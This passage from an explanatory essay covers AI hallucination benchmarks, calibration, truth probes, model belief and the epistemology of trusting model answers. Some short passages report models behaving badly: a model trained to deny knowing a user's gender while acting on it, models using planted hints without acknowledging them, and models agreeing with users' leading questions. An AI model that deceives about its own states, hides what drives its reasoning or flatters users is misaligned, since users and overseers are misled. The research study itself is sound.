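| When was a person born whose only mention is in one local obituary? | Yes, for many questions of this kind, because the facts are arbitrary and the text leaves many of them out |
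| Do two rare drugs interact? | It depends on how strongly facts about each drug indicate the answer |
| Who wrote a particular journal article? | Usually not, because websites and other articles repeat the details |

The last row shows the limits of this reasoning. Models have often invented references, even though most real references appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such details less reliably than a database. Models can also repeat popular myths, which the theorems don't cover because they assume the training text is true. The theorems give only a minimum error rate, so even when that minimum is zero, a user needs evidence that the model answers this kind of question correctly.

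## How accurate models are and whether they know their limits

People have to measure a finished model's error rate on a particular kind of question, because it can't be derived from theorems. A user needs to know how often the model's answers are right. It also matters whether the model abstains, or states less confidence, when it is likely to be wrong.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that software wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models can't search, and they are instructed to answer only if confident, because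 abstaining is better than being wrong.

A separate model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong, while "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt. Two scores combine these marks:

Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

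Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Here c, p and i are the numbers of right, partly right and wrong answers, and a is the number of abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or if it never answers. At launch, a model that always abstained would have come fourth out of 36.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it abstained on or answered only partly correctly. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. One gets 50 right and abstains on 40, so its rate is 10/50, or 20%. The other gets 85 right and abstains on 5, so its rate is 10/15, or 67%. Yet the second model's answers are more reliable, since 89% of them are right, compared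 with 83% of the first model's.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its AA-Omniscience test with version 1.1. At the start of November, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right and an index of 46. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model got about 22% of questions wrong. On the other 10% it abstained or was partly right. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 69% (22/32). But a user who got a definite answer, meaning one that was simply right or wrong, had about a 76% chance of getting a right one (68/90).

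Google's Gemini 4 models gave far fewer wrong answers. The table uses scores from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Missing figures were calculated from the formulas and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of definite answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
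| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same index, 46. But if a process had to be right 90% of the time to justify a belief, as in the example of the Victorian botanist, believing Argon's definite answers to questions like these would meet that standard and believing Fable 5.1's would not, even though Fable 5.1 gets many more questions right.

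The index treats these models as equals because it takes off only one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. With a penalty of three points (a threshold of 0.75), the scores per 100 questions would be about 2 for Fable 5.1, 42 for Argon and 44 for Carbon. With a penalty of nine points, Argon would be ahead of Carbon, and Fable 5.1 would be far below zero. These figures assume that the models would answer the same questions under a harsher penalty, but a model might abstain more if its instructions stated the penalty.

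### Do the abstentions fall in the right places?

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that the model can recognise its limits. On the original version of the test, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, which Artificial Analysis reported for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Argon's results are better evidence, because it also answered about half the questions correctly. About 96% of the answers it gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 96% of the whole test right by answering everything, but no model in the November results got more than 68%. It is much more likely that Argon mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It may still have declined many that it could have answered, and only a test that made it answer everything would show how many.

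Scores on the original version rose quickly. Between November 2025 and September 2026, the best index went from 4.8 to 44 and the highest accuracy from 39% to 67%. But the most accurate models didn't become much more likely to abstain when they didn't know the answer. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for accuracy, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same version, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. The shares of questions the model got right and wrong each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so its index was the same. A user who switched to Fable 5.1 would have got more correct answers, but each definite answer would have been slightly less likely to be right.

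By 17 November 2026, newer models had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on version 1.1, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Stated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and state how confident it is. To measure its calibration, researchers collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and work out what share of each group is right. A calibration curve plots that share against the stated confidence, and for a perfectly calibrated model the curve is a straight diagonal line. This table shows invented results for 1,000 answers:

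| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Number right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 99% | 400 | 364 | 91% |

This model is overconfident at every confidence level. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is 8.7 percentage points. The gap matters most in the last row, where a user who takes "99%" literally expects 4 errors in 400 answers, but there are 36.

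The model's confidence is still informative, because answers with higher confidence are right more often. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. It is about 0.73 for this table. Someone with the table could correct for the overconfidence by reading "99%" as 91%, but this would not help if the ranking were random.

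*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found in October 2026 that corrections of this kind may fail on new questions. The researchers studied Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They had it answer a question, then asked it whether its answer was true and compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens "True" and "False". They used 500 trivia questions to convert this comparison into a calibrated probability that the answer was right. Their system showed an answer only if this probability was above a threshold of 65% in one test and 85% in another.

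Averaged over the two thresholds, the system answered 20.2% of 2,000 new trivia questions and got 23.0% of those answers wrong. The researchers then trained an adapted copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 examples that they had marked as right or wrong. With this judge, the system answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong. The number of right answers rose from about 311 to 528, while the number of wrong answers stayed about the same, at 93 before and 90 after.

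The improvement carried over only partly to a second set of 500 factual questions, for which the researchers deliberately kept the calibration from the trivia questions. The trained judge did better than the simpler filter, but under the study's scoring rule it did worse than a system that always abstained. This suggests that an 85% confidence figure from the same model can correspond to different rates of correct answers on trivia and on another set of questions.

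They also tried training the model itself to abstain, using rewards that penalised errors, but found no consistent gains. Their training runs were small, so developers with more computing power might do better. The grading also counted correct answers in unexpected words as wrong, but the trivia result held up when people reviewed some of the responses. Gemini 4 Argon's results show that some larger models abstain far more selectively, at least on the questions in AA-Omniscience.

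### Asking the same question several times

Users can also look for signs of uncertainty by asking a model the same question repeatedly. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Software can automate this check, but it has to detect when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues did this in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, groups those with equivalent meanings and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If pⱼ is the share of answers in group j, the entropy is:

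H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Suppose we ask a model ten times where the Victorian botanist was born. Eight answers give Leeds, in wordings such as "Leeds" and "He came from Leeds in Yorkshire", one gives York and one gives Hull. The three groups have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is about 0.64. If all ten answers named the same town, H would be 0, and if they named ten different towns, it would be about 2.30. A method that compared only the wording could also give 2.30 for the original ten answers if each was worded differently, which would make a fairly stable answer look like a guess.

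Semantic entropy is good at detecting arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. A model whose training data didn't include a person's birthday may well give a different date each time. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that checks based on agreement can miss consistent errors. If many web pages confuse the botanist with a namesake from York, a model trained on them may answer "York" ten times out of ten, and the entropy is then 0, as it would be if the answer were right.

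Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, 100 wrong with answers that vary, and 100 wrong with the same answer every time. A consistency check rejects all the varying errors, along with 40 right answers that the model did not give every time. Of the 860 answers left, 760 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. The model repeats all 100 remaining errors, so sampling it another hundred times would not reveal them. Such errors may be one reason why comparing five runs identified the wrong answer in only 60% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested.

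Disagreement between runs is therefore stronger evidence against an answer than agreement is for it. Asking a second model can help if it was trained on different text, but it may repeat the first model's mistake if both were trained on the same web pages. A user who suspects that an answer repeats a popular myth needs a source that doesn't depend on those pages, such as a parish record for the botanist's birthplace.

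### Differences between subjects

Accuracy also varies by subject, and the best model in one field may not be the best in another. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 had the highest in business and Grok 4 in health and science.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how reliable it is about facts. At launch, gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's broader index, which includes coding and mathematics, but poorly on AA-Omniscience because it so often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than some models that were more capable overall, such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

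The test is a poor measure of how well models know recent facts. Jackson and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the original questions first became answerable in 2025. Voting rules can change between elections, so a high score on expert knowledge is weak evidence that a model without search will correctly tell someone where to vote.

### Chosen questions, changing models and missing tools

AA-Omniscience can't show how often a model is right about what people usually ask, because its questions are deliberately hard. As models improve, Artificial Analysis makes the test harder by removing questions that too many of them answer correctly. This is partly why version 1.1 has only 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model gets 4,000 of 6,000 questions right, or 67%. If a new version leaves out 1,500 of the questions it got right,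 its score falls to 2,500 out of 4,500, or 56%, although the model hasn't changed. Most models did score lower on version 1.1, and the company attributes this to the new set of questions.

The answer key can be wrong too. Artificial Analysis also revised questions that turned out to be ambiguous or contain errors, and a model marks the answers. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If 3% of the key were wrong, that would hardly affect a comparison between models that scored 40% and 60%, but it could account for most of the apparent errors of a model that scored 96%.

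A user also can't infer much about a single answer from an overall score. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the index hardly changed. That makes the ranking more trustworthy, but a model could get the same total every time and still give different answers to the woman's question about her two medicines.

Published figures go out of date quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced a week-old model with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 54% for the new model, down from 60%. A product name may also cover more than one model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system passed requests it flagged for safety to older Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output across the tests.

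Even one developer's figures for one model can change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in early copies and 2% in a copy saved about three hours after the first. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Artificial Analysis later reported a hallucination rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra on its own test. This needn't conflict with OpenAI's figures, because a hallucination rate depends on how hard the questions are and on whether it leaves out the ones the model got right. A reader who sees only a 2% hallucination rate can't tell what the model was wrong about or how often it abstained.

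AA-Omniscience also measures what models can recall without tools, whereas many people use systems that search. Searching would make many of the test's questions easy, so the scores probably understate how accurate those systems are. Recall still matters, because a model relies on it to choose what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer who asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol). A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing, and the pages it finds may make its mistaken answer look well supported.

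## Whether a model believes or knows anything itself

On the strict transmission view, the woman with two medicines can't learn by testimony that they interact unless the model knows it. Honesty also seems to depend on the speaker's state of mind. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Suppose a developer trains a model to output that the sky is green. The model isn't lying if it has come to believe this, or if it has only learned a reflex and has no belief about the sky. Anyone who calls a model dishonest in this sense therefore needs evidence of what it believes.

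### Five definitions of knowledge

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. They count a model as believing that Berlin is the capital of Germany, for example, if it gives that statement high confidence compared with alternatives such as Hamburg.

They also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Respondents read a made-up story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated their agreement with a statement of each account from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 means "agreed" and 1 or 2 means "disagreed".

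| Account | A model knows a statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it and believes nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | It is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
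| Intellectual virtue | It is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | The model believes it, and this helps it get relevant matters right | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The same answers can count as knowledge on one account and not on another. A small model, Llama-3-8B, correctly answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but it also said that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers conflict, so on the first account it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it does know this on the second account, because it could explain the classification step by step. They also conclude that it knows this on the fifth, because the belief mostly leads it to correct answers.

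The first account is too strict for people as well. People know the axioms of arithmetic, though nobody believes everything that follows from them. The second is too generous if it accepts any good explanation, because an explanation may have had no influence on the answer, like the leaflet the woman never read. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning.

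Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists whether models have knowledge now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were about evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. When asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes, while 21% of the computer scientists said no and 55% said yes. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample may not be representative. Even if the 53 philosophers had been chosen at random, the 54% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

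### Is it a category mistake to say that a model knows something?

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that attributing human-like knowledge to a model is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is. They call what models have instead "knowledgeS", with the S standing for "simulated". They consider only the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and hold that models meet none of its three conditions. They argue that belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states, that a model's explanations describe how an answer arose without giving reasons that support it, and that models do not seek the truth.

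The last point misapplies the definition, which requires only that the statement be true. "Paris is in France" is true whoever produces it and for whatever purpose. The point about belief assumes that nothing in a machine could be a mental state, which critics dispute. Krzanowski and Lipińska also allow that future AI might meet the definition. If so, current models only lack something that later ones might have, and attributing knowledge to them is at most an ordinary error, unlike attributing a colour to a number, which no technical progress could make correct.

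The survey doesn't refute Krzanowski and Lipińska, since philosophers can be wrong about concepts. But if attributing knowledge to models were an obvious mistake, we would expect more than a third of the philosophers to have answered that models can't have knowledge even in theory. Krzanowski and Lipińska themselves note that reliabilism allows for knowledge in animals and machines.

### How researchers look for beliefs inside a model

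A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that receives some of these numbers but not the text. To train one, researchers run many statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country" through the model. They take the numbers for a token at the end of each statement, because only the last tokens can carry information about the whole sentence. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to bring this number closer to 1 for true statements and closer to 0 for false ones.

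In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about five subjects and tested them on a sixth, with impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a different model, LLaMA 30b, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes classified about 82% of a set of scientific statements correctly. They then tested similar probes on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. Even after they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy reached only 53% to 60%.

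Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It gives a probe a statement and its negation, and requires the two outputs, p₊ and p₋, to add up to about 1 without both being near 0.5. Training minimises the average of this quantity:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. But a probe can reach zero by outputting 1 for every statement without a "not" and 0 for every statement with one, regardless of which statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes came close to doing this. At the model's last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and were right about 55% of the time.

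Better training data can fix a probe's failure with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that is harder to fix. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score just as well as one that detected truth. The difference would appear only on disputed or unknown matters, where a probe would be most useful but nobody can check its answers.

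An accurate probe doesn't necessarily reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own predictions.

### Four standards for belief

The same two philosophers proposed a remedy a year later. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, hold that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

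- **Accuracy.** What researchers decode from it is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal representation by altering it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it then recommends holding up a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice. In a simpler version of this test in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to represent truth and measured how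 this changed the probabilities a model gave to "True" and "False".

Uniformity is the least convincing standard, as Herrmann and Levinstein partly concede. They include it because a uniform state is easier for researchers to find and interpret. But a model that stored facts about cities and facts about numbers in different ways could still rely on both, and we wouldn't deny that people have beliefs if their brains turned out to work that way.

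### What newer probes have found

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a baseline that uses only the wording of a statement. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller correctly classified 97% of Spanish–English translations, compared with 49% for the baseline. This is hard to explain by wording, since the two subjects share so little vocabulary. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55% in one with 70 billion. The 7% score means that the smaller model's probe had learned something that nearly always gave the wrong answer when the comparison was reversed.

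Training on statements together with their negations seems to help find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. *Social Priors* (2026) found a single such direction in Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and translations, along with their negations, and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. In the median version, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 96% of the time. However, with a threshold that let only 1% of false statements pass as true, only half of the true ones passed. This is good evidence that the models represent something close to truth, but the direction is a poor basis for deciding whether a model believes a particular statement.

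Truth probes may still not be detecting belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The paper does provide evidence against another explanation, that the probes track whether people have believed a statement. The pattern that separated falsehoods people of a past era believed from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the pattern that separated true statements from false ones.

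Another difficulty is that beliefs are supposed both to track the facts and to guide action, and in a model these roles may belong to different signals. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study in which a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. In some models, altering the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often they abstained. So the signal that influenced whether a model answered was not the best indicator of whether its answer was right. People can show a similar split, as when someone knows the statistics but still feels and acts as if flying were dangerous, but we then hesitate to say what they really believe.

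### Can a model report its own states?

Asking a model what it believes would be simpler, but it could answer as people in its training text would, without any access to its own activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes four conditions for an introspective report from Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. This dependence must be internal, meaning that the model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

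Lindsey tested this by adding a concept's activation pattern to a model while it ran, then asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could detect such changes and name the concept, though not in every trial. The paper also found that small open models with two or three billion parameters had some of this ability, and that it generally increased with model size.

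In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to the text they were given. The models may therefore have detected that something was odd without detecting that it was inside them. In another kind of experiment, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well, so the models' success was not evidence that they had special access to their own internal states.

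Other results are mixed on whether models have special access to their own states. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgments about whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. These results matter more for whether we can learn a model's beliefs by asking it than for whether it has beliefs, because a dog can believe that its owner is at the door without being able to report or examine the belief.

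### Does confidence respond to evidence?

On the Bayesian view, beliefs are degrees of confidence that evidence should change in particular ways. If H is a hypothesis, E is new evidence and θ is what one already accepts, then E confirms H if P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ), disconfirms H if P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ), and is irrelevant to H if they are equal.

*From Evidence to Belief* tests whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o follow these rules. The researchers asked questions from sets of school science, trivia and mathematics problems, first alone and then with various passages of evidence, and recorded each answer and the model's confidence in it. These are GPT-3.5-turbo's results on the science questions:

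| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% |
| Correct explanation | 94% | 84% |
| Explanation with its sentences replaced by conflicting ones | 83% | 57% |
| Correct explanation plus some conflicting sentences | 95% | 85% |
| Explanation of a different question | 71% | 53% |

Correct explanations raised the models' confidence, as they should. Irrelevant explanations lowered both confidence and accuracy, though they should have left confidence unchanged. Conflicting evidence had no consistent effect across models and measures. In a further test, evidence from a more authoritative source raised stated confidence but did not always make the answers more accurate. The researchers conclude that the models do not have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense.

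The failure with conflicting evidence is less clear than it looks, because the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and the answer could change. On the mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 74% to 93%, while the share of right answers fell from 8% to 2%. Suppose the model first answers "12" with 74% confidence, then reads a faulty solution and answers "15" with 93% confidence. Its confidence in "12" can now be at most 7%, so the evidence has lowered it, as the theory requires. To test the rule properly, researchers would have to measure confidence in "12" both before and after the model reads the solution.

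The failure with irrelevant evidence is more serious but partly excusable, because someone who receives a passage with a question can reasonably assume that it is relevant to the answer. Passages from a completely different subject are easier to recognise as irrelevant, and they did affect the models less. Both models are now old, and the researchers had no human results for comparison.

### One number behind sixteen answers

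Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, we don't need to look inside a model to tell whether it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such assumptions predict what models do. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

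They used 16 prompts for each case. In some they asked the model for a probability, in others they asked for a decision, and in others they offered a bet. Suppose a bet wins 2 if the patient is ill and loses 1 if the patient is healthy. If p is the probability of illness, the bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, which means when p is above one third. A model with a settled belief should therefore take this bet in the same cases in which it chooses to test when given the instruction "test the patient if the probability of illness is above one third".

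Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief about each case by a single number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z/(1 − z))

where αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate for kinds of instruction and subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable.

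This is stronger evidence of coherence than the Bayesian study gives, and it comes from newer models. But this kind of coherence may not be enough for belief. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with various thresholds would pass the kidney test perfectly, and few people think spreadsheets have beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that the spreadsheet can't answer questions about other subjects, such as werewolves. But then there is no sharp line for how many subjects a system must handle before it has beliefs.

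Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so two conversations with the same model could involve different beliefs. It may be better to ask what a model believes in a particular conversation than what it believes in general.

### What would change each side's mind

Functionalists say that a state is a belief if it functions as one, by responding to evidence and guiding what the system does. For example, Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat its user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model used the feminine form *allée*, and its written reasoning gave the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly, it output that it had no such information. Something in the model functioned as a belief that the user is female, despite the model's denial.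 But the researchers could confirm this only because they could read its reasoning, and they conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Functionalists should become more confident that a model has beliefs if altering one internal state changed its answers, plans and bets together, as a change of mind would, and less confident if every task depended on a separate state. An interpretationist could ignore both findings as long as the model's behaviour stayed coherent, but should stop attributing beliefs to models if capable ones regularly accepted a bet in one wording and refused it in another.

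People deny that models have beliefs for different reasons, and only some of the reasons are open to evidence. One is that models are trained only to predict words. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. Another is that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this claim, and experiments can test it. The probes that worked on Spanish translation after being trained on number comparisons count against it, while the probe that failed when "larger" became "smaller" counts in its favour. But someone who holds that belief requires consciousness won't be persuaded by probes or bets, and would need evidence that models are conscious or an argument that unconscious belief is possible.

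On either the functionalist or the interpretationist view, a model may believe some facts and not others. If a model gives the same answer about a common drug interaction however the question is worded, and uses it correctly when planning a patient's treatment, it plausibly believes that the drugs interact. If that belief also comes from a reliable process and could not easily have been false, a reliabilist has little reason to deny that the model knows it. The same model may have no belief about where an obscure botanist was born if it names a different town each time someone asks.

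## When it is rational to believe a model's statement

Most people who ask a model a question have to decide whether to believe its answer without ever finding out whether the model believes it. Philosophers of testimony study the same decision about human speakers, and they disagree about how much a hearer needs to know about a speaker to reasonably believe what the speaker says.

### Do hearers need reasons to trust a source?

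Reductionists say that hearers are justified in believing a speaker only if they have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and no undefeated reason for doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the positive reasons must not ultimately depend on testimony. Suppose a friend says he has a new puppy. You hear him say it, you remember that what people told you usually turned out to be true, and you infer that he has a puppy. Justification from testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference.

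Global reductionists ask for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, and it is hard to see how anyone could get them. If you check what Alice says by asking Bill, you then need someone to vouch for Bill, and nobody has time to confirm enough history or medicine in person. Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is too varied to have a single level of reliability, since your friends probably know more about their own taste in music than about politics. Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. For example, you have such reasons when a friend says they have a new pet and you have met the last three pets they told you about.

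Both versions seem to demand too much of young children. A three-year-old can learn from her parents that her grandfather was a sailor, but she hasn't lived long enough to check their track record. Non-reductionists conclude that people need no positive reasons to believe what others tell them, and are entitled to believe it unless they have reason for doubt.

Reductionists reply that this right would permit gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, you see aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and you read in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence that this is false, but you also have no idea whether these aliens tell the truth, so it seems irrational to believe it. Some philosophers compromise by requiring adults, but not young children, to have reasons for believing what they are told.

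Even if we have a presumptive right to believe people, that right may not extend to models. Thomas Reid, an early non-reductionist, based the right on human nature. People tend to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. Models have no such tendency to tell the truth, and their training can reward correct answers on one topic and pleasing ones on another. Users tend to believe what they read, but this is dangerous unless something makes the source truthful. Users' sense of when to distrust a speaker developed among people, and experiments suggest it works badly with models.

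A non-reductionist could base the right on something else, such as the fact that developers reward models for correct answers. But that fact is a positive reason for trust, which is what reductionists require, and it is a much stronger reason for arithmetic than for local history. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on AI and testimony, proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists use one system as a model of another. This is a good way to find questions, but an analogy supports a conclusion only where the two things are relevantly alike. The user would still have to establish that the AI system tends to tell the truth.

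The usual objections to reductionism are also weaker when the source is a model. The regress about Alice, Bill and Carly arises because reductionists want reasons that don't rest on anybody's testimony. Someone deciding whether to believe a model can use human testimony, such as a drug reference or a published test, without reasoning in a circle. Most adults had also learned a lot from people before they used a model, so they aren't in the position of the three-year-old. The objection would be harder to answer for a child who had grown up asking a model about everything.

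Local reductionism is therefore the better policy for adults who use models, even if non-reductionism is right about people. Many users probably follow non-reductionism instead. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users are likely to accept an answer that has no citations unless they know of a reason not to.

### How much an answer should change a user's mind

Reasons for trust come in degrees, and Bayes' theorem shows how much difference an answer should make. Let H be the statement that the woman's two medicines interact, and let S be the event that the model says they do. Then:

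P(H | S)/P(not-H | S) = P(H)/P(not-H) × P(S | H)/P(S | not-H)

The left side is the odds of an interaction after she reads the answer. These equal the odds she started with multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this answer if the medicines interact divided by its probability if they don't.

Suppose she starts at even odds, and the model answers "yes" for 95% of pairs that interact and for 10% of pairs that don't. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If the model answers "yes", her odds become 9.5 to 1, and she should be about 90% confident that the medicines interact.

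Suppose instead that she asks, "These two interact, don't they?", and the model tends to agree with its users. It still answers "yes" for 95% of the pairs that interact, but also for 60% of those that don't. The ratio falls to about 1.6, so after a "yes" she should be only about 61% confident that the medicines interact, even if the answer is worded the same as before. If the model answers "no" despite her hint, she should be about 89% confident that they don't interact.

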